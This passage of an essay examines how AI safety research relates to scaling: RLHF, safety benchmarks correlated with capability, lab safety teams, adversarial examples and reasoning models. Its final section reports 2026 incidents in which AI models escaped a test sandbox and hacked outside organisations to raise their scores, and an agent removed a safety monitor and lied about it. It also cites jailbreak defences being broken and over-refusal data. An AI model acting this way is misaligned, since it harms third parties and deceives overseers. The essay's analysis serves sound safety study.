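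Restating a worry in this way is often good science, because it turns a vague fear into a question that evidence can answer. But some of the original objection may get lost. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* describes what happened when researchers used moral dilemmas to test whether a machine behaves ethically. In one dilemma, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a bridge. Philosophers invented these cases to explore why sacrificing one person to save five seems acceptable in one and not in the other. A benchmark needs a correct answer, which the philosophers never supplied. Whoever builds the benchmark has to choose one, and that choice settles whose values the machine should follow without raising the question openly.

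Questions about who should build a system, or whether anyone should, are even harder to score. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that machine learning researchers tend to regard such questions as outside their role. They see their job as producing models that perform well, and expect other people to deal with the consequences later. A safety subfield can fit into this division of labour without challenging it.

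### Learning from human feedback

The most important example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues applied to deep learning in 2017. Christiano, then at OpenAI, worked on it because he was worried about alignment. The method avoids the Midas problem by having people judge a model's behavior rather than specify in advance what it should do.

For a language model, the process usually has three steps. First, people write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, the model produces several answers to the same question and people say which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

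P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without the penalty, the model may learn to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

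A model trained on human feedback is less likely to insult its user and more likely to do what the user asked. Both changes make the model safer and easier to sell. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original, which had 175 billion parameters. Although this result could have supported using smaller models, OpenAI applied the method to its large ones and released ChatGPT that November.

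In early 2023, Christiano and a critic argued about the consequences of RLHF in the comments on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic thought that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also thought that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, adding the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in capability research. He later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he thought behaved too erratically to be commercially viable. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

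Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, which others would have developed anyway because it was useful. He also thought that the public had been underestimating language models and would soon have found out what they could do, at the latest when GPT-4 came out. He estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, and worried even more about how many companies had joined the race.

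Both figures are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, and they concern the release of ChatGPT, for which RLHF was only partly responsible. Even the higher figure is small compared with the years over which AI has been advancing. But if, as Christiano argued, others would soon have developed the method because it was profitable, safety researchers could have left it to them and worked on something less profitable. Christiano partly agreed. He thought waiting would have been reasonable, because much of the follow-up research had worked poorly until models became stronger. He was also more troubled by safety-minded people helping to train language models at all than by RLHF itself.

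RLHF has not solved the problem that motivated it. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a 2023 summary of a survey, says that the technique "offers new capabilities but faces many old problems". The reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is true or good for them, and people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand. These defects have given safety researchers many more problems to study, while the technique works well enough for companies to sell the models.

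### What safety scores measure

If safety and capability overlap this much, a company could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how easily that could happen. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and it captured about 71%. Then they checked whether the models that ranked highest on this score also ranked highest on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

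| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 33.2% |
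| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, MT-Bench and TruthfulQA are capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability. That proportion depends on which benchmarks they chose, and they left out areas such as transparency that had no established tests.

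The improvement is real even when the correlation is high. Someone who asks a medical question is better off with a model that repeats fewer myths, whether the developer achieved this through safety research or by buying more chips. But on such a benchmark, scaling counts as safety work. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave these problems to scaling and concentrate on those that larger models will not solve. Some problems get worse with scale, as the bottom rows of the table show. Sycophancy also rose with capability in models that had not yet been trained for chat, so human feedback cannot be the only cause.

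Ren and colleagues suggest three ways capability research can pass for safety research: people assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety, companies under public pressure report whichever safety scores have gone up, and researchers describe their work as safety research to win grants. The correlations show that all three are possible, but the study did not measure how often they happen or whether anyone intends to mislead.

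Later studies support the main finding but complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to be more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same property, but more capable models did markedly worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The exception was tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, which measured something distinct from capability. However, the models that refused harmful requests most often also tended to refuse harmless ones most often.

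The BBQ benchmark shows how a bias test can turn into a reasoning test. In one question, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might say John, but so might one that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ resembled their results on reasoning tests more than their results on other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a company could appear to have reduced prejudice when it had only improved the model's reasoning.

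*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model has to identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the official scale, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Models with more general knowledge also tended to score higher when the scoring gave credit for catching unsafe records, but hardly at all when it gave credit only for recognising safe ones.

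The same study contains good evidence that safety is more than a by-product of capability. On AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, Amazon's Nova-Pro had a safety score of 0.75 and Mistral-Large had 0.24. Their scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, were close, at 46.9% and 44.0%. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once, and a model can avoid harm on AgentHarm by failing at the task. But such a large safety gap between similarly knowledgeable models suggests that developers' safety work matters a great deal.

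### Impact statements

Conferences have also tried to make researchers consider the consequences of their work. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms and benefits. Almost none of the earlier papers that Birhane and colleagues examined had mentioned possible harm, so the rule at least raised the subject. However, researchers wrote the statements after finishing the research, and NeurIPS said it would not reject a paper because of the statement alone.

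In a 2021 study, Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of the broader impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. Authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but differed widely in how specific and how certain they sounded. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the 2020 papers for *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. By then, NeurIPS had replaced the separate statement with a checklist. ICML later introduced its own requirement, but supplied a standard sentence for authors who thought their work had no consequences worth highlighting.

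Citing Ashurst's research, Kou and colleagues say that mainstream machine learning rarely engages with social questions in depth. It would be unfair to expect much more from a paragraph at the end of a paper, since most authors have no say in how large the next frontier model will be or when a company releases it.

### Safety teams inside laboratories

In July 2023 OpenAI founded a "superalignment" team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, over four years. No laboratory had previously made such a large and specific public commitment to safety research.

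The promise was less generous than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. If OpenAI's total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's AI compute, a fifth of the mid-2023 amount would have been about 6% of the total a year later and less than 2% after two years.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". That month *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received its promised share of compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research, and Altman agreed that the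 company had much more to do.

Integration has some merit, since product developers can easily ignore a separate safety team. But it also removed the only group with a public claim to a fixed amount of compute, which made it much harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. Leike soon joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Their departures may have moved safety expertise to companies that valued it more, but those companies were also competing to build advanced AI.

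A more recent dispute concerned what safety staff may tell outsiders. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

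The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models. He answered that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

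Outsiders cannot settle who is right without seeing what the researchers disclosed. A company has legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher could break a reasonable rule for a good cause. But the company writes the rules on sensitive information, and those rules also determine how much an evaluator can learn. Employees who have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may say too little, even if OpenAI did not intend to silence anyone. Safety staff can therefore have expertise and good intentions but little power to slow a project that their employer wants to finish.

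### The case for absorption

Many people in the field would call most of this a success. Twenty years ago, someone worried about misaligned AI could do little more than write an essay, but now they can join a team, use established methods and publish at the same conferences as everybody else. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so safety research is not being ignored. On this view, critics should not expect good safety work to displace scaling, and continued scaling does not mean that safety work has failed.

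Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Several developers also added safeguards before releasing models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. Most such measures are still voluntary, although a few governments have begun to require some of them by law.

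The comparison with brakes assumes that the safeguards work. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned good safety ratings in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when people deliberately tried to get around its defences. Nearly all leading developers publish capability benchmark scores, while few report much on responsible AI. Bengio and colleagues add that testing before release has become less reliable because models recognise tests more often and exploit loopholes in them. Safety research has made progress, but the models have changed at least as quickly.

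The biological safeguards can also support a more hostile reading, in which they allowed developers to release models despite a danger the developers could not rule out. One commenter on Finke's analysis argues that the world would be slightly safer if the laboratories had no safety teams, because the teams' work cannot prevent extinction and the companies would be easier to shut down without them. This is risky because companies without safety teams might release worse models, and it dismisses the people whom better safeguards protect today. But it follows from the belief that nobody yet knows how to control a much more capable system. Critics who only wanted developers to take more precautions have got much of what they asked for, but those who wanted developers to wait have not, and better precautions make it harder for them to persuade others that waiting is necessary.

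## What happened when scaling seemed to stall

A laboratory can respond to a safety critique by doing more safety research while continuing to enlarge its models. Poor performance should be harder to tolerate, because it undermines the reason for paying for the next model. Neural network researchers have faced seriously disappointing performance at least three times. Most of the field turned to another method only once, decades before the scaling era.

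### The retreat from neural networks

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can and cannot do.

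The best-known limitation concerns "exclusive or", a task in which the machine must answer yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂ and the threshold be t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t is at least 0. Either input alone must produce a yes, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t. Their sum therefore exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the machine wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on. A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects "at least one", another detects "both", and the output subtracts the second from the first. But in the 1960s nobody had a good way to train more than one layer of weights.

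Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which draws on interviews with many of the participants, found that neural network research was declining before the book came out. The book is usually blamed for ending the research for more than a decade, but two of the three main American groups had already moved to other work. Rosenblatt had continued, but he could not raise enough money. The Navy could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, as DARPA was then called, could offer millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Marshall Yovits, a former Navy funding official, doubted that more money would have helped, because the hardware of the time was inadequate.

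These dates do not rule out Minsky and Papert's influence, since their arguments had been circulating since the mid-1960s. Olazaran thinks these arguments contributed to the crisis and that the book then settled the dispute. Its proofs covered networks with one trainable layer. It offered only an "intuitive judgement" that deeper networks would do no better, yet many readers took it as a verdict on the whole approach. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block protested in a 1970 review that deeper perceptrons were mostly unexplored, but he could point to little more than their promise. By then symbolic AI had the funding, the institutions and the better results.

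Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility" and to annoyance that money was going to misleading applications. But he said that more than half of *Perceptrons* was about surprising things perceptrons could do, and blamed a scientific culture in which people wanted a single verdict on every mechanism. Yuxi Liu's *The Perceptron Controversy* gives a more technical explanation, that neural network research collapsed in the 1960s because the networks could not scale and revived in the 1980s because backpropagation let them scale. Papert, by contrast, wrote that the new networks ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease".

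Papert and Liu may each be right about different networks. The network in Papert's main example learned exclusive-or in 2,232 training cycles, which takes hardly any computation. But a commenter on Liu's essay estimates that TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program of the early 1990s, needed about 20 trillion calculations. The CDC 6600, the fastest computer of the mid-1960s, could do about three million a second, so it would have taken about eleven weeks. With the right algorithm, researchers could have kept working on the approach using toy problems, but making it useful would have taken a great deal of computer time.

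Researchers who left neural networks could also move to other kinds of AI. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Haigh (2023) found that the AI group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, a period many people now call an AI winter. Neural networks declined while the field as a whole grew, which fits Kuhn's account of how scientists give up a paradigm. Papert, an early critic of scaling, warned in 1988 that networks "scale very badly". This was a reasonable inference from the toy problems of the day, but it proved badly wrong.

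### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image it had previously recognised. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues slightly altered a picture that a network had classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence, and the network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Other networks often made the same mistake on the same altered image, so the mistake was not an accident of one training run.

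Goodfellow attributed this to many tiny changes adding up. Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of the 150,000 numbers in an image, and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes every number by 0.004, about one step on a 255-step brightness scale, always in the direction that raises the sum. The sum rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by about 0.015. A network can therefore handle random noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

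Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered a deeper explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered photographs of dogs, for example, so that a network classified them as cats, then labelled them as cats and trained a new network on them. Every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network recognised unaltered photographs far better than chance. The patterns added to the photographs were invisible to people but evidently carried real information about what a photograph shows. On this account, training a network only for accuracy rewards it for using these patterns.

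The most durable defence has been to include attacked images in the training data. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to about 46%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 87%, a large loss in a field that rewards record accuracy. Many defences that seemed to sacrifice less accuracy did not last. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had accepted in 2018, and defeated six completely and one partly.

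Researchers have also tried scaling up this kind of training. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to it and reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, and judged it impractical to get much closer to that by scaling. They estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture actually showed. Some of the model's errors therefore came from flaws in the test, but most were real mistakes.

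Very strong systems have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that amateurs could beat but that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program far better than any human player. In October 2025, researchers from several leading laboratories reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken 12 recent defences for language models, most with a success rate above 90%.

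Adversarial examples have led to thousands of papers but have not made researchers give up deep learning. They had no alternative that was immune, since adversarial examples also fool decision trees, support vector machines and other older methods. Switching would have reduced accuracy without removing the problem. The failures also appear mainly when somebody looks for them, so for years most customers had no reason to care. Researchers could treat robustness as a specialty and leave the rest of the field as it was.

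### The disappointments of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar difficulties at Google and Anthropic. A common explanation was that laboratories were running out of good new text. That December, Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. Sam Altman wrote that "there is no wall". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, charging 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its API in July.

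The losses OpenAI published in 2026 suggest that loss was still following the scaling curve. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, as expected, but many customers did not find the difference worth the price. OpenAI's later models had losses below 0.8, a drop nearly as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. So the shortage of text did not stop pretraining from improving, though it may have made each improvement harder.

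OpenAI already had another use for its compute when the bad news came. In September 2024 it had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. A laboratory trains such a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or coding tasks. The model attempts each problem many times, the program grades the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. With enough training, the model starts to check its own steps and go back when one fails.

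OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) compared the two kinds of model on AIME, a 15-question mathematics competition. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. With more compute at the time of answering, o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. Other laboratories soon built their own reasoning models, changing where they used compute without trying to use less of it.

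### The sceptics' forecast and what followed

The AAAI survey came out in March 2025, six months after o1, and 76% of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. Probably not all 475 respondents answered that question, because they chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

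According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel thought existing systems planned poorly over long periods, could not keep learning after training, had no structured memory of events and were weak at reasoning about causes. Yet 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. If the same people answered the questions about scaling and a pause, at least 46% doubted scaling and also opposed a pause.

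These doubts had little effect on spending because most of the doubters were academics, and the companies with the compute did not need their agreement. Academics could still discuss other directions, as AAAI Fellows did that spring at roundtables for CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025).

Progress after the survey was faster than its results suggested. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In May 2025, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, and his colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

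Mathematics is stronger evidence, because a model cannot have memorised the answer to an open problem. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

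None of this strictly refutes the 76%, who were asked about general intelligence, not puzzles or theorems. The phrase "current approaches" was also ambiguous. Someone who took it to mean ever larger pretraining runs could say that reinforcement learning was the missing new idea, but someone who counted o1 as a current approach would find these results harder to reconcile with their answer. The forecast about symbolic methods is just as hard to score. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions for Lean, a symbolic program that checks every step, and the AAAI chapter on reasoning had recommended combining learned and formal methods in this way. But a neural network wrote the proofs, and nobody can say what percentage of the achievement was symbolic.

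### LeCun's and Chollet's objections

Reasoning models often write answers of 10,000 tokens, and get more answers right by doing so. Yann LeCun had expected long answers to fail because he assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct would then be (1 − e)ⁿ. If e were 0.1%, an answer of 500 tokens would have a 61% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens would have a chance below 0.005%. The algebra is correct, but models can recover from errors by noticing a mistake and going back.

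LeCun now rests his case on the physical world, not on mathematics or programming. This distinction is reasonable, because a program can easily check millions of attempted proofs, while a robot that practises pouring tea breaks cups. Video might answer LeCun's argument about data, but Alan Mackworth goes further in his chapter for AAAI. He argues that a system mostly learns correlations if it only watches the world, and that it can test what causes what by acting.

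Even so, Mackworth sees no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level abilities, and describes researchers training robots in simulation over very large numbers of trials. If simulators become realistic enough, robots could practise much as reasoning models do, and LeCun's objection would be considerably weaker. Otherwise, he may be right about a large part of intelligence, even though he was wrong about long answers.

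Chollet objects to how people measure progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. A developer with unlimited training data can train a system in almost any skill, so a high score is little evidence of intelligence unless one knows how much training the system had. He designed the ARC puzzles to require little prior knowledge and to make memorised answers useless.

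For years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% on the original ARC test in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only 5% in 2024. That December an early version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but argued that simply enlarging the older models would not have achieved it. His figures support that argument. The change from GPT-4o to o3 raised the score by about 70 points, while using 172 times the compute, which is between seven and eight doublings, raised it by about 12 points, or 1.6 per doubling.

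Chollet's later tests have not lasted as long. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games without instructions. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored below 1%. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up, and Astra scored 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Chollet's supporters can point to the 30-point difference between Astra's two scores, because engineers did some of the adapting. But 79% without such help is a remarkable improvement on the scores in the spring. Chollet's definition of intelligence survives these results, but it has become much less useful for predicting which tasks will stay hard for the leading laboratories.

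### How much of the progress came from scale

The clearest published evidence comes from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which described its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a large model it had already pretrained, and to a much smaller one from Alibaba's Qwen family. It also trained the small model to imitate R1's written reasoning.

| Starting model | Further training | Score on AIME 2024 |
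|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | None | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 71.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Imitating R1 | 72.6% |

The top two rows start from the same pretrained model, so the entire 55-point gain came from the new training. Size mattered too, since similar training took the smaller model only to 47%, although the two models also differed in design and data. But the last row shows that a small model could match the large one when trained to copy reasoning the large one had produced. Scale may therefore matter more for discovering good ways to reason than for using them.

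OpenAI's models show a similar pattern on Kaplan's capability index. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o from a larger pretraining run, while o1 gained 15.5 from learning to reason. o3 added another 6.5 after OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute roughly tenfold. At least at that stage, introducing reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the score more than scaling it up did.

Most of the progress in 2025 therefore probably came from a new method, which worked best on models that were already very large. Scale seems to have become more important again in 2026. OpenAI's most dramatic advances came from models with a much lower pretraining loss, though laboratories were also spending more on reinforcement learning and on longer answers. No laboratory has published an experiment that separates these causes for its best models, so any exact division would be a guess.

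### A rescue or a successful prediction?

Lakatos would ask whether the change in what "scaling" meant led to new predictions or only explained away a failure. Dotan and Milli point out that his test is hard to apply to machine learning because a type of model is not a theory and contains no claims that could be false. But researchers make such claims about their models, and the test can apply to those.

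The case for calling it a rescue is that the meaning of "scaling" broadened. The scaling laws of 2020 made specific predictions about loss, and the Chinchilla paper kept to the same quantities when it corrected them. By 2025, "scaling" also covered reinforcement learning and longer answers. A belief that more compute will help somewhere is much harder to refute than a predicted curve. If o1 had failed, supporters of scaling could have looked for yet another place to spend the money. The scaling laws also did not predict that GPT-4.5 would disappoint customers, or that the next large gain would come from a different kind of training.

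The case for a successful prediction rests mostly on dates. OpenAI released o1 two months before the reports about Orion, so it cannot have invented the method to explain them away. Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) had already measured how a game-playing program could trade compute during training for compute during play. OpenAI also published curves for o1 that rose steadily with both kinds of compute, which implied that more of either would bring higher scores. Scores did rise with more compute on o3 and the models that followed. This success counts for more by Lakatos's standard because LeCun's formula implied the opposite for long answers, and many of the AAAI respondents expected human-level reasoning to need a large symbolic component.

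The second case is stronger. By Lakatos's test, the programme was progressive in 2025 and 2026 because its new version led researchers to expect gains, which they then achieved. In 1970, Block could only promise that deeper perceptrons would work once somebody found the mathematics, whereas OpenAI had a working model before most people knew there was a problem.

But the successful prediction was only that a method which has begun to improve steadily with compute will keep improving for some time, which is narrower than the slogan. There is much less support for the older hope that larger pretraining runs alone would be enough, and Chollet's claim that progress would need new ideas also came true. Neither success settles whether present methods will lead to general intelligence. The verdict could change if laboratories kept adding compute of every kind and repeatedly fell short of the expected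 gains, but one disappointing model followed by a better method is not enough to change it.

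## What happened when models caused harm

When larger models seemed to stop improving, laboratories found another use for their compute. In 2026 they faced a safety problem instead. Their models worked extremely well, but some broke into other organisations' computers without being asked to. That year is a better test than any earlier one of whether such events change what the field does, because several companies admitted to break-ins by their models and the people who could slow development said publicly that it should slow.

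### The pause that critics asked for in 2023

Three years earlier, critics had little more than arguments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Dawn (2026), the campaign had little success. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known backers, started xAI the same year.

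The signatories had no example of a model that had already done what they said a future model might do. A laboratory could therefore reply, as Dario Amodei still does, that nobody would have known how to use the extra time.

### The incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models got out and attacked outside systems to score higher on the test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and admits that one of its own teams had noticed warning signs in late May and that the company should have responded sooner.

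Other companies reported similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a break-in by its model in August. In September Google said that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to the incident list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. The government did not learn of it until September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

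By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, *Fortune* reported. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes one of the later cases, in which an agent removed a safety monitor from some code and then lied about it.

In his September essay, Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and that the economic cost was minimal. It happened during a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have. But Hugging Face was not part of the test, and a company that loses control of a model during a test can't rely on testing to keep the model under control. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though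 he has given no calculation for this forecast.

None of this gave researchers a reason to doubt that scaling works, since the models had shown more skill than their makers expected. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blamed their reinforcement learning. Redwood Research, an outside group that examined the OpenAI models, thought the models were trying to get a better score and saw no long-term scheme. Developers could therefore treat this as a training and monitoring problem and start fixing it without questioning the size of their models.

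### The staff letter and the resignations

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). This was a more modest request than the one in 2023, because the signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary and did not ask anyone to stop training immediately. More than 1,200 people had signed by July 29, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026).

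*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count from the first evening that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Very few people from xAI signed in those first hours. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably included many people who do not build models, so the share among researchers may have been higher.

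Critics replied that the industry was asking the US government to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says this complaint has merit, as do suspicions of virtue signalling and naivety about China. The signatories' best answer is that laboratories are racing each other, but that does not excuse a company for skipping precautions it could take alone without falling far behind.

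In September the criticism came from people who had left AI companies. Jacob Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more careful. He quit the industry and wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as ETV Bharat reports in *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, complained that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* credits Coxon's resignation with helping to bring fear of severe AI risks into the mainstream. His work at both companies made him hard to dismiss as an outsider, and he no longer had an employer whose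 product he might be promoting.

### The laboratory heads agree

Pachocki had already written that month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* described this as an odd statement from the head of research at the company releasing models fastest.

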